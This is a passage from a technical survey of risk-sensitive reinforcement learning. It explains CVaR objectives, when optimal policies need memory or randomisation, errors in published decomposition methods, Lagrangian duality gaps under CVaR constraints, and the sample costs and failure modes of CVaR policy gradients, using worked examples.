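A weighted average cannot be lower than its smallest term, so the agent loses nothing by always taking the action with the smallest $W(a)$. For example, with $b = 10$ and a first cost of 10, gambling with probability $q$ gives $3q + 4(1-q) = 4 - q$, which is lowest at $q = 1$. Repeating the argument backwards through the episode gives a deterministic policy on the augmented state that is optimal for the best $b$, and therefore for CVaR. The argument applies only when CVaR is the sole objective; randomisation can become useful again when the agent optimises another objective subject to a limit on CVaR.

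Bäuerle and Ott tried their method on a casino game. A gambler starts with a capital of 5 and plays five rounds, betting any whole amount up to the current capital and winning each round with probability 0.8. Betting everything each round gives the highest average, but it leaves the gambler with nothing about two times in three and with 160 otherwise. This policy was still optimal at $\alpha = 0.877$. At $\alpha = 0.025$ the best policy was never to bet, and between these levels the range of final capital narrowed as $\alpha$ fell. The gambler needs no extra memory, because the current capital already reflects all gains and losses.

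### What the threshold does to behaviour

An agent that minimises the excess over $b$ treats all total costs up to $b$ as equally good. If the safe/gamble example had a third action that always costs 9, that action would be as good as safe after a first cost of 0, because a total of 9 is still outside the worst half and the CVaR remains 13. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, showed that several policies can share the lowest CVaR and proposed an algorithm that chooses the one with the best average among them. In the example, this algorithm would prefer safe to the action that costs 9.

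Once the accumulated cost reaches the threshold, every further unit counts equally, so the agent minimises the average further cost. A guaranteed cost of 4 is then equivalent to a one-in-a-thousand chance of 4,000. The agent never prefers a gamble to a guaranteed cost below the gamble's average, because the excess over the threshold is a convex function of cost. But after a bad enough start, it no longer takes special care to avoid rare, very large harms, which is probably not what a developer who chose a tail objective intended.

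What the agent has to remember also depends on how harm accumulates. *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost* (Chapman, Fauß and Smith, 2021) studies cases where the peak matters rather than the sum, such as the highest water level in a storm sewer. The agent must then remember the highest cost so far. The method is otherwise similar, in that it fixes a threshold, solves the augmented problem, and searches over thresholds. If the safe/gamble example counted only the larger of the two costs, playing safe after a first cost of 10 would leave the peak at 10, and gambling would raise it to 15 one time in five. Always playing safe would be optimal here, with a CVaR of 10, so the agent could forget the first cost.

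### Tracking a changing risk level

The unused threshold can be any real number, and its range grows with the length of the episode. A risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so it is easier to cover with a grid. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) therefore proposes adding the current risk level to the state instead of the unused threshold.

Their method builds on the description of CVaR as an adversary who may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to $1/\alpha$. In an episode with several steps, the adversary can apply this multiplier in stages. If the current risk level is $y$, the adversary multiplies the probability of each next state $x'$ by some $\xi(x')$ between 0 and $1/y$, so that the new probabilities still add up to 1. The risk level then becomes $y\,\xi(x')$. For a fixed policy,

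$$\text{CVaR}_y(C) = \max_\xi \sum_{x'} P(x')\,\xi(x')\,\text{CVaR}_{y\xi(x')}(C \mid x').$$

Under the policy that gambles only after a 10, the adversary doubles the probability of the 10 from 0.5 to 1, and the risk level rises from 0.5 to 1. At that level CVaR is the plain average, so the value is $10 + 3 = 13$. After a 0, the multiplier and the risk level are both zero, so only the worst case counts, which is 4 for safe and 15 for the gamble. The recalculation halfway was wrong because it kept the risk level at 0.5 after a 10 instead of raising it to 1.

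Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler had proved this decomposition for fixed policies. Chow and colleagues turned it into a method for finding policies by letting the agent choose the best action for each state and risk level. They claimed that one run gives the optimal policy for every starting $\alpha$, and they tested the algorithm on path planning in a grid with thousands of states. On the safe/gamble example, the algorithm gives the right answer, 13.

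The method of Chow and colleagues can calculate a value better than any policy can achieve. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) traces this error to the order of the choices. In the real problem, the agent commits to a policy and the adversary then picks the worst multipliers for that policy. In the method, the adversary picks the multipliers first, which gives the agent the advantage of choosing its action knowing the resulting risk level.

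The counterexample uses payoffs, where the lowest outcomes are the worst. Half the time, the agent receives 10 and has nothing to decide. The other half, it chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 50 with probability 0.4. At $\alpha = 0.5$, taking the certain 0 gives a CVaR of 0. Gambling gives

$$\frac{0.2 \times (-50) + 0.3 \times 10}{0.5} = -14.$$

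The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the method reports 4. To reduce the value to 0, the adversary would have to put all the probability on the state where the agent has a choice. The risk level there would then be 1, and the agent would respond by gambling, for an average of 40. The adversary does best by giving that state a probability of 0.6, at which both actions are worth 0, and the overall value is $0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 10 = 4$. In a real episode no adversary moves first, so the agent has no adversary's choice to respond to.

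A finer grid of risk levels does not remove the error, which also affected several later algorithms and an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. Hau and colleagues suspect that researchers missed it because the decomposition is correct for evaluating a fixed policy. They also proved that a similar decomposition works for value-at-risk, because its formula for payoffs is a maximum over risk levels and two maximisations can be done in either order. The unused-threshold method is also unaffected, because it consists of two minimisations, which can be done in either order too.

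Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, showed that the method's CVaR estimate for a policy is never worse than the true value, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. In an example they examined, an agent chooses between actions A, B and C. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the method selects B, although C is best.

The same example shows that a better algorithm could not fully fix the approach. The best policies for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state with the same current risk level, 0.5. But the best action there is B for a starting level of 0.25, C for 0.5 and A for 0.75. A deterministic policy that depends only on the state and the current risk level must take the same action in all three cases, so it cannot be optimal for all three. Godbout and Durand therefore advise training a separate policy for each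 target risk level.

They also describe the unused-threshold method as limited to one risk level at a time, which seems too pessimistic. The rule in the safe/gamble example, to gamble when less than 1.25 is left, does not depend on $\alpha$. Starting it at $b = 0$ gives the best policy for $\alpha = 1$, and at $b = 14$ the best policy for $\alpha = 0.05$. Bäuerle and Ott similarly found casino policies for twelve risk levels by solving the augmented problem once and varying the starting threshold.

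*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to learn policies for all risk levels in a single run. It also addresses a weakness of the original method, which gives the agent no signal until the episode ends. If the episode never ends, the usual iterative solution can converge to a value of zero everywhere, which is useless for choosing actions. The new version penalises the agent at each step for any increase in the overrun. With $b = 4$ and a first cost of 10, the first penalty is 6. When $b$ is not negative and there is no discounting, the penalties add up to the final overrun, so the best policy does not change.

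Muni and colleagues add that most policy-gradient methods still search only among memoryless policies. On the safe/gamble example, such a method could not bring the tail average below 14, however long it trained.

### Nested CVaR

Everything so far concerns static CVaR, which is calculated from the total cost of an episode, as assessed at the start. Nested CVaR avoids the need for memory by changing the objective. It applies CVaR at the last step, treats the result as a cost, applies CVaR again one step earlier, and so on back to the start. *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (Ruszczyński, 2009) developed this approach for a broad class of risk measures and derived dynamic programming equations for it. Under nested CVaR, the best action in a state depends only on what can still happen, so plans are time-consistent and a memoryless policy is enough.

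However, nested CVaR gives a different value from static CVaR. Rigter gives an example with two steps, each with two equally likely outcomes, so there are four equally likely endings. The worst two have losses of 4 and 2. At $\alpha = 0.5$, static CVaR is their average, 3. Nested CVaR assumes the worse half at both steps, so it in effect averages only the worst quarter of episodes and gives 4.

Chow and colleagues explain the difference in terms of the adversary's budget. Under static CVaR, the product of the multipliers along an episode can be at most $1/\alpha$, so the adversary cannot make the worst happen at every step. Under nested CVaR, the adversary gets a new budget of $1/\alpha$ at each step.

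The gap between static and nested CVaR can grow large over a long episode. Suppose an agent takes 100 independent steps, each with a 5% chance of a cost of 1. The average total is 5, and the static CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ is about 9.9. The nested CVaR is 100, because the worst 5% of outcomes at each step have a cost of 1. The probability of incurring that cost at all 100 steps is about $10^{-130}$.

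In the safe/gamble example, the two measures also disagree about which policy is best:

| After 0 | After 10 | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 14 | 14 |
| gamble | gamble | 14 | 16 |
| safe | gamble | 13 | 16 |
| gamble | safe | 14.2 | 14 |

Nested CVaR ranks the policy with the lowest static CVaR joint last. Rigter describes nested risk as potentially much more conservative than static risk and harder to interpret. But it can also be less conservative. In the last row the nested value is slightly lower than the static one, so a developer cannot treat nested CVaR as an upper bound on the average of the worst episodes. Researchers have nonetheless applied it to learning from human feedback, as Ni and Lai note.

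## When a tail constraint requires randomisation

An agent that only has to minimise CVaR never needs to randomise. But developers also want the agent to do its job, and the policy with the lowest tail cost may do very little. A more realistic goal is to maximise reward while keeping CVaR within a limit, and the best policy for that goal may have to make some choices at random.

### A requirement that neither action meets

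Křetínský and Meggendorfer show this with a single choice between two actions. Outcomes in their example are payoffs, so the worst are the lowest. Action a always yields 5. Action b yields 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The agent needs an average payoff of at least 6 and a CVaR of at least 2 at $\alpha = 0.05$. Action a fails because its average is only 5. Action b averages 9, but its CVaR is 0 because its worst 5% of episodes all yield 0.

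Memory cannot help, because the agent makes only one decision and nothing has happened before it. A random draw can. If the agent chooses b with probability $q$, its average payoff is $5 + 4q$, and it gets nothing in a fraction $0.1q$ of episodes. While that fraction is below 0.05, episodes that pay 5 make up the rest of the worst 5%, so

$$\text{CVaR}_{0.05} = \frac{(0.05 - 0.1q) \times 5}{0.05} = 5 - 10q.$$

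| Probability of b | Average payoff | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 6.2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 0 |

Any probability from 0.25 to 0.3 meets both requirements.

Action b is no safer when a draw selects it. It still yields nothing one time in ten, but at $q = 0.25$ the agent takes it so rarely that these episodes make up only half of the worst 5%. The agent meets the CVaR requirement only when probabilities are calculated before the draw. Once the draw selects b, the agent follows a policy that would fail the requirement on its own.

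The need for randomisation comes from combining an objective with a limit, so it can also arise when the limit is on average cost. Suppose the maintenance agent, which either deletes files at once or checks with their owner first, has a limit of 0.15 on its average cost. A deterministic policy that doesn't use the first job's result can delete at once on only one of the two jobs, for a reward of 5. If the agent also tosses a coin to decide whether to delete at once on the other job, its average cost is exactly 0.15 and its average reward is 5.5. Dufour and Genadot (2019), in *A convex programming approach for discrete-time Markov decision processes*, proved that randomised policies that depend only on the current state can do as well as policies that use the whole history, for a broad class of problems with limits on expected totals.

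### Drawing once and remembering the result

In a variation by Křetínský and Meggendorfer, the agent repeatedly chooses between a and b, and its payoff is the long-run average reward per step. Action a gives a reward of 5 and leaves the agent in the same state. Action b moves the agent permanently, with a 90% chance of reaching a state that gives 10 per step and a 10% chance of reaching one that gives nothing. The requirements are the same as before.

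A memoryless agent that chooses b with any positive probability at each step will eventually choose it. Even at 1% per step, the chance that it has not chosen b after 1,000 steps is about 0.00004. Almost every episode therefore ends as if the agent had chosen b at the start, and the CVaR is 0. The agent must instead randomise once per episode, selecting b with probability 0.25 at the start, then remember the result and stick to it.

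In a further variation, b moves the agent only with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise leaves it in place. A deterministic policy can now succeed by using the environment's randomness. It plays b for $k$ steps and a from then on, with $k$ chosen so that the probability of having moved, $1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k$, is between 0.25 and 0.3. If $\varepsilon$ is $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, $k$ must be between roughly 302,000 and 374,000. The state looks the same at every step, so the agent must count steps, using a separate memory state for each. Halving $\varepsilon$ doubles the number of memory states, so the number of states grows exponentially with the number of bits needed to write $\varepsilon$ down.

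An agent that can update its memory at random needs only two memory states. It starts in "play b" and after each step switches to "play a" with probability $3\varepsilon$. The switch is three times as likely as the move, so the agent moves before it switches in about a quarter of episodes.

A 19-bit counter can count to 302,000, so the exponential growth matters less than it might seem. If the state included the step number, the deterministic policy would not need to count at all. In the variation where b moves the agent at once, the agent would still need to toss its coin at the first step, but with the step number in the state it could play a from the second step on without remembering the result.

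### Mixing policies and mixing outcomes

The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula also shows what happens to CVaR when an agent chooses between whole policies at random. For two policies with costs $C_1$ and $C_2$, let

$$f_i(b) = b + \frac{\mathbb{E}[(C_i - b)^+]}{\alpha},$$

so that the CVaR of each policy is the minimum of its $f_i$. If the agent follows policy 1 with probability $q$ and policy 2 otherwise, its expected excess over $b$ is the weighted average of the two policies' expected excesses. Hence

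$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\text{mix}) = \min_b \{ q f_1(b) + (1-q) f_2(b) \} \ \ge\ q \min_b f_1(b) + (1-q) \min_b f_2(b).$$

The inequality holds because the CVaR of the mix uses one threshold for both policies, while the right-hand side uses the best threshold for each policy. The CVaR of the mix is therefore at least the weighted average of the two policies' CVaRs, which is at least the lower of the two.

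Randomising is easy to confuse with diversification, which does reduce risk. Take again the two independent jobs that each have a 3% chance of a cost of 100, and so a CVaR of 60 at $\alpha = 0.05$. If an agent does half of each job and incurs half of each cost, its CVaR is 50.9, because the two jobs rarely go wrong together. If it tosses a coin to choose one job and does that job in full, its CVaR is still 60. CVaR is convex in the cost but concave in the mixing probability. Křetínský and Meggendorfer state the corresponding result for payoffs in a lemma that is worded as if it averaged outcomes, but their proof averages probability distributions, so the result is about randomising.

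### Two policies are enough

Now let the agent have a reward $R$ that is separate from its cost $C$, and suppose it has to maximise $\mathbb{E}[R]$ while keeping $\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C)$ at or below $d$. By the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula, a policy meets this limit exactly when some threshold $b$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[(C-b)^+] \le \alpha(d - b).$$

When $b$ is fixed at the value that suits the best policy, the expected reward and the expected excess are both averages over episodes, so both change linearly when the agent mixes policies.

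We can plot every deterministic policy on the augmented state (the ordinary state plus the unused part of the threshold) as a point, with its expected excess on the horizontal axis and its expected reward on the vertical axis. The agent can reach any point on the line between two policies by choosing one of them at random at the start of each episode, and mixing more policies fills in the polygon around all the points. The limit on expected excess is a vertical line, and the best policy is the highest point of the polygon on or to the left of it. That point is either a corner, which is a single deterministic policy, or the place where the line cuts an edge, which is a mix of the two policies at the ends of the edge, so the agent never needs to mix more than two.

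The safe/gamble example, in which the agent chooses after a first cost of 0 or 10, can require both memory and randomisation. Suppose playing safe also earns a reward of 1, and the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ must not exceed 13.5. This limit rules out memoryless agents, whose CVaR is always 14. The only deterministic policy that meets it is to gamble only after a 10, which has a CVaR of 13 and an average reward of 0.5.

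At $b = 10$, the expected excess is 1.5 for that policy and 2 for always playing safe, and the limit is $0.5 \times (13.5 - 10) = 1.75$. A coin toss between the two policies therefore meets the limit exactly and raises the average reward to 0.75. The two policies differ only after a first cost of 10, so the agent could wait until then to toss the coin and get the same result.

One such coin toss is enough in any finite problem with episodes of fixed length, if the state includes the step number. For a fixed $b$, the best policy solves a linear program with one balance equation for each augmented state and one more equation for the limit. This program has a solution in which the agent randomises in at most one augmented state, and only between two actions.

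This also bounds how much reward is lost by forbidding randomisation. Suppose the agent reaches that augmented state in one episode in a thousand, and its choice there changes the later reward by at most 10 on average. The best deterministic policy then earns at most 0.01 less than the best randomised one. The loss can be large when a single decision determines most of the outcome, as in the choice between a and b, but it tends to be small when an agent makes many small decisions.

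### Whether the augmented state is sufficient

Bäuerle and Ott proved that the augmented state is sufficient for agents whose only goal is to minimise CVaR. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) cited that work as proof of a stronger claim, that under a CVaR constraint some optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the step number, the current state and the accumulated cost.

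The choice between a and b is a counterexample to the claim that a deterministic policy is always optimal. If the agent maximises average payoff subject to a CVaR of at least 2, the best deterministic policy averages 5, while choosing b with probability 0.3 averages 6.2. The mistake does not restrict the actor-critic algorithms in the same paper, which search among randomised policies on the augmented state.

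In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) suggested that the form of the optimal policy under a CVaR constraint might still be an open question. As they understood Bäuerle and Ott, that work had not discussed constraints. They raise this in an appendix that compares CVaR constraints with the stricter limit their own method handles, which the agent must respect in every episode. The method adds the remaining safety budget to the state and imposes a very large penalty once the agent exceeds it. The result is an ordinary MDP, so the agent doesn't need to randomise. A mix of two policies respects such a limit in every episode only if both policies do, and then the one with the higher reward is at least as good as the mix.

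An averaging argument answers most of this doubt. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) applies it to limits on expected cost when the transition probabilities are uncertain. Without that uncertainty, the argument runs as follows:

1. Take any policy, however much of the history it uses.
2. For every step and every augmented state, work out how often the policy chooses each action there, averaged over all the histories that lead to that state.
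3. Define a new policy that chooses actions with those frequencies and looks only at the step and the augmented state.

The new policy reaches each augmented state, and takes each action there, exactly as often as the old one, so it has the same expected reward. It also has the same expected excess over $b$, because the augmented state includes the unused threshold at the end of the episode. Once $b$ is fixed, a CVaR limit is a limit on expected excess, so if the old policy met it, the new one does too. Randomised policies on the augmented state are therefore sufficient for episodes of fixed length.

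### When the permitted policies leave a gap

With an ordinary limit on average cost, any mix of two permitted policies is also permitted. This can fail for CVaR. At $\alpha = 0.2$, action a still has a CVaR of 5. Action b now has one too, because half of its worst fifth of outcomes pay nothing and the other half pay 10. But if the agent chooses b with probability $q$, the CVaR is

$$\text{CVaR}_{0.2} = \begin{cases} 5 - 2.5q & \text{if } q \le 8/9, \\ 20q - 15 & \text{if } q > 8/9. \end{cases}$$

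The CVaR falls to about 2.8 at $q = 8/9$, then rises back to 5. If the CVaR must be at least 5, each action alone is permitted but no mix of the two is, so the set of permitted policies is not convex.

This causes trouble for Lagrangian methods, which replace a limit with a penalty and adjust the penalty's weight during training. Return to $\alpha = 0.05$ and a required CVaR of 2, and let the agent maximise

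$$\text{average payoff} + \lambda\,(\text{CVaR}_{0.05} - 2).$$

Action a scores $5 + 3\lambda$ and action b scores $9 - 2\lambda$. No mix of the two scores higher than the better action, because the CVaR of a mix of payoffs is never above the weighted average of their CVaRs. The agent chooses b and breaks the limit when $\lambda$ is below 0.8, and chooses a and earns only 5 when $\lambda$ is above 0.8. No value of $\lambda$ leads the agent to choose the best permitted policy, which earns 6.2. At $\lambda = 0.8$ both actions score 7.4, which is 1.2 above the true optimum, and this difference is called a duality gap.

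Suppose that training at $\lambda = 0.8$ switches between the two actions and chooses b 60% of the time. The CVaRs of the two policies, weighted by how often each was in use, average exactly 2, and the average payoff is 7.4, so a developer could easily conclude that the limit holds. But an agent that actually chose b in 60% of episodes would get nothing in 6% of them, so its CVaR would be 0.

Fixing the threshold closes the gap. At $b = 5$, a CVaR of at least 2 corresponds to an expected shortfall below 5 of at most $0.05 \times (5 - 2) = 0.15$. Action a has an expected shortfall of 0 and action b has 0.5. With a penalty weight of 8 on the shortfall, a scores $5 + 8 \times 0.15 = 6.2$ and b scores $9 - 8 \times 0.35 = 6.2$, which is the true optimum. Every mix also scores 6.2, so the penalty alone does not determine how often the agent should choose b. The developer still has to find the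 probability of choosing b that just meets the shortfall limit, which is 0.3.

In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) proved a general result of this kind. With the thresholds fixed, there is no duality gap if some policy meets the limits with room to spare. They criticise earlier Lagrangian methods for whole-episode CVaR, including Chow and colleagues', because nobody had shown a meaningful relation between the penalised problem and the original one.

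Lee and colleagues apply CVaR to the rewards and costs of individual steps, pooled over time, and leave open whether duality holds unconditionally in their setting. For the CVaR of a whole episode's payoff, the gap of 1.2 shows that duality can fail when the threshold is left free, even though action a meets the limit by a wide margin.

### Several tail limits at once

Křetínský and Meggendorfer also used the gap between permitted policies to prove that CVaR requirements on several separate payoffs, such as one for each kind of harm, can be hard to satisfy together.

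The construction starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The agent chooses "true" or "false" for each variable, and a CVaR requirement like the one that only pure a and pure b could pass forces it to choose one outright. After each choice, the agent moves at random to one of the clauses that the choice satisfies. Each clause has its own payoff with its own requirement, and the agent can meet all the requirements only if some assignment satisfies all the clauses.

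Deciding whether any policy can meet such a set of requirements is therefore NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. When all the requirements constrain averages, this kind of problem is easy, because the agent may be partly "true" and partly "false".

The NP-hardness result depends on the number of payoffs growing with the problem. For any fixed number of payoffs, Křetínský and Meggendorfer give a polynomial-time method that works when each payoff depends only on where the agent ends up. The hardness result therefore need not deter a developer with two or three categories of harm.

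### Reachability and long-run averages

The theorems of Křetínský and Meggendorfer cover two kinds of payoff, weighted reachability and mean payoff, but not costs that add up over an episode. In weighted reachability, the payoff depends only on which of several target states the agent reaches first. The mean payoff is the long-run average per step. The agent has less to remember with these payoffs than with total cost, because nothing accumulates on the way to a target and no finite stretch of an episode changes a long-run average. If there is only one requirement, whether on the payoff's expected value, VaR or CVaR, a deterministic memoryless policy is enough.

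An agent that must meet requirements on both the average and the CVaR may have to randomise. For reachability objectives, it needs no memory if every policy is certain to reach a target or if no target has a negative payoff. Otherwise, it may have to avoid the targets in some episodes but not in others, and two memory states are enough to do this.

Two memory states are also enough for the mean payoff. In the first, the agent looks for a region to settle in. At some point it switches at random to the second, and from then on it aims for the highest average payoff within that region. The random switch lets it settle in each region with the right probability.

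Křetínský and Meggendorfer showed that both problems can be solved in polynomial time when there is a single payoff. The VaR of a reachability payoff must be one of the values that payoff can take, so an algorithm can try each in turn. With the VaR fixed, all the requirements are linear in how often the agent uses each action, and linear programming finds a suitable policy if there is one.

Another long-run criterion applies CVaR to the cost of a single step once the process has settled into a steady pattern. If the cost alternates between 0 and 2, every episode has a long-run average of 1, but the worst half of the steps cost 2. Xia and Glynn (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Long-Run CVaR Criterion*, proved that a deterministic memoryless policy can minimise this kind of CVaR. For a fixed $b$, a step with cost $c$ counts as

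$$b + \frac{(c-b)^+}{\alpha},$$

which depends only on the current state and action. The agent therefore faces an ordinary problem about averages. Only the costs that single steps can have need trying as values of $b$. A joint search over policies and thresholds is still not convex, and Xia and Glynn found that it can have several local minima.

A later result seems to conflict with this, but it concerns an agent that seeks risk by maximising the average of its highest rewards. Xia, Yu and Glynn (2023), in *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes*, proved that such an agent may need to randomise, though never between more than two actions in one state.

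Suppose one action always pays 5, and another pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The best fifth of outcomes averages 5 under either action. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between them, the best fifth averages 6.25. Mixing spreads the outcomes out, which helps an agent that wants extreme successes but hurts one that wants to avoid extreme failures. Xia and colleagues note that the agent no longer needs to randomise when it minimises CVaR instead.

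The table lists what is sufficient for each problem. The rows for totals assume fixed-length episodes and a state that includes the step number.

| Outcome | Goal | Memory beyond the current state | Randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total over an episode | Lowest expected cost | None | None |
| Total over an episode | Highest expected reward with a limit on expected cost | None | Between two policies |
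| Total over an episode | Lowest CVaR | Unused threshold | None |
| Total over an episode | Highest expected reward with a limit on CVaR | Unused threshold | Between two policies |
| Total over an episode | Highest expected reward with a limit on cost in every episode | Remaining budget | None |
| Reachability or mean payoff | One requirement, on the average, VaR or CVaR | None | None |
| Reachability | Requirements on the average and CVaR | None, or two memory states if the agent may avoid targets with negative payoffs | Yes |
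| Mean payoff | Requirements on the average and CVaR | Two memory states | Yes, including in the memory |
| Several reachability payoffs | A CVaR requirement on each (NP-hard) | None if no payoff is negative, otherwise two memory states | Yes |
| Several mean payoffs | A CVaR requirement on each (NP-hard) | Can be infinite | Yes |
| Cost of a single step in the long run | Lowest CVaR | None | None |
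| Reward of a single step in the long run | Highest average of the best outcomes | None | Between two actions in one state |

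## Training on the worst outcomes

Dynamic programming needs the transition probabilities and a value for every state. A robot controller or a language model usually has to learn from sampled episodes instead. Its policy is a neural network with weights $\theta$, which an algorithm adjusts in small steps. To lower CVaR, the algorithm must estimate how CVaR changes with the weights.

### The CVaR policy gradient

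Assume that cost varies continuously, and start from the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula. At the best threshold $v$, a tiny change in the threshold leaves the total unchanged, so only the effect of $\theta$ on the expected excess matters. Let $p_\theta(\tau)$ be the probability of an episode $\tau$. Its derivative equals $p_\theta(\tau)$ times the derivative of its logarithm, so

$$\nabla_\theta\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-v)^+\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

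The probability of an episode is a product of transition probabilities and action probabilities. Only the action probabilities depend on $\theta$, so the algorithm can calculate $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)$ without knowing how the environment works. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the equivalent gradient for payoffs and turned it into an estimator. For a batch of $N$ episodes with costs $C_i$, it becomes

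$$\hat g = \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(C_i-\hat v)^+\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}),$$

where $\hat v$ is the cost at the edge of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the batch. The algorithm then moves $\theta$ a small step in the direction opposite to $\hat g$, which makes the actions in the costliest episodes less likely.

Suppose a delivery robot chooses between a short route and a long one. Its policy has a single weight $\theta$ and picks the short route with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 0$ this probability is 50%, and the derivative of the log-probability is +0.5 for the short route and −0.5 for the long one. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a batch of 32 episodes, the worst tenth is 3.2 episodes, so the threshold is the fourth-highest cost.

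| Route | Cost | Cost past the threshold | Derivative | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 40 | 30 | +0.5 | +15 |
| Long | 22 | 12 | −0.5 | −6 |
| Long | 13 | 3 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Long | 10 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 28 others, either route | below 10 | 0 | ±0.5 | 0 |

The products add up to 7.5, and dividing by 3.2 gives a gradient of 2.34. With a step size of 0.1, $\theta$ falls to −0.234 and the robot takes the short route 44% of the time.

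The algorithm must subtract the threshold from each cost. If it weighted the four worst episodes by their full costs, the products would be +20, −11, −6.5 and −5. These add up to −2.5, so the robot would take the short route more often. Tamar and colleagues showed that this naive estimator does not approach the true gradient however large the batch is, and that its error can be arbitrarily large.

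### What more samples would cure

In the example, 29 of the 32 episodes have no effect on the update. With 512 episodes and $\alpha = 0.01$, the sixth-highest cost is the threshold and only five episodes contribute. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) calls $\alpha N$ the effective sample size. For 512 episodes to contribute at this risk level, the developer would have to run 51,200.

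Those five episodes may not be representative. About one in 170 batches of 512 episodes contains no episode from the policy's true worst 1%, and the algorithm then learns from the five worst episodes in the batch. The estimated threshold is also biased. Tamar and colleagues proved that, under some smoothness conditions, the resulting gradient bias shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{N}$.

Sample-complexity theory confirms that small risk levels are expensive. Suppose that harm is yes or no and that one action causes it with probability $\alpha$, another with probability $\alpha - \varepsilon$. Their CVaRs are 1 and $1 - \varepsilon/\alpha$. Telling the two actions apart takes on the order of $\alpha/\varepsilon^2$ trials. If the CVaRs differ by $\delta = \varepsilon/\alpha$, that number is

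$$\frac{\alpha}{(\alpha\delta)^2} = \frac{1}{\alpha\,\delta^2}.$$

For a difference of 0.1, this is about 1,000 trials at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 10,000 at $\alpha = 0.01$.

Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, used a pair of actions like this to prove a lower bound for every algorithm. Their measure is regret, the total amount by which the policies used during learning fall short of the best achievable CVaR. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $K$ episodes, and total payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the regret on the hardest problems grows at least in proportion to

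$$\sqrt{\frac{SAK}{\alpha}}.$$

Cutting $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.01 multiplies the regret by ten, and the agent needs a hundred times as many episodes to reach the same average shortfall.

Wang and colleagues also gave an algorithm that achieves this rate, but their proof required payoffs to vary continuously, with a density bounded away from zero. Payoffs that measure harm often don't meet that condition, and without it they could only prove a rate with $1/\alpha$ in place of $\sqrt{1/\alpha}$. Chen (2026) showed in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* that the same algorithm achieves the better rate for any distribution of payoffs.

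Other terms in Chen's bound still grow as $1/\alpha$, and they dominate until $K$ exceeds roughly $S^2A^2H^4/\alpha^2$, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode. For 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and $\alpha = 0.01$, that threshold is about 40 billion episodes. The guarantee also covers only problems with finitely many states and known rewards, so it is little help in estimating how many episodes a neural network would need.

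Instead of running more episodes, one can assume a shape for the tail of the loss distribution. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a method by Davar and colleagues that fits an extreme-value distribution to the losses above a threshold and extrapolates from it. The method estimates the gradient one policy parameter at a time, so the number of evaluations grows with the size of the network.

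### Blindness to success

More episodes do not help when all the episodes in the tail look the same. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in a maze where a short path and a long path lead to a target worth 16 points. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. Each step loses one point, up to a total of 32. The short path has the better average return, but the long path has the better CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$.

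Early in training, up to 90% of episodes reached neither the target nor the guard, and all of these scored exactly −32. With cost defined as the negative of the score, the worst 5% of episodes all have a cost of 32, which is also the threshold $\hat v$. Every weight $(C_i - \hat v)^+$ is therefore zero, and the policy stops changing. The agent would have to cut the share of these failures from 90% to below 5% before its CVaR improved.

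Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success". During training, their agent correctly took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but the algorithm discarded all of those episodes because none was among the worst 5%.

They also proved that larger batches make the problem worse. If a fraction $\beta$ of episodes share the worst outcome, and $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, the chance of escaping within $n$ updates is at most

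$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}.$$

With $\beta = 0.25$, $\alpha = 0.05$ and 400 episodes per batch, the chance of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million. With small batches, training can escape by luck. In a batch of 30, the threshold is the second-highest cost. About once in 500 batches, at most one episode has the worst outcome, so the threshold drops below the cost of that outcome and the gradient may no longer be zero.

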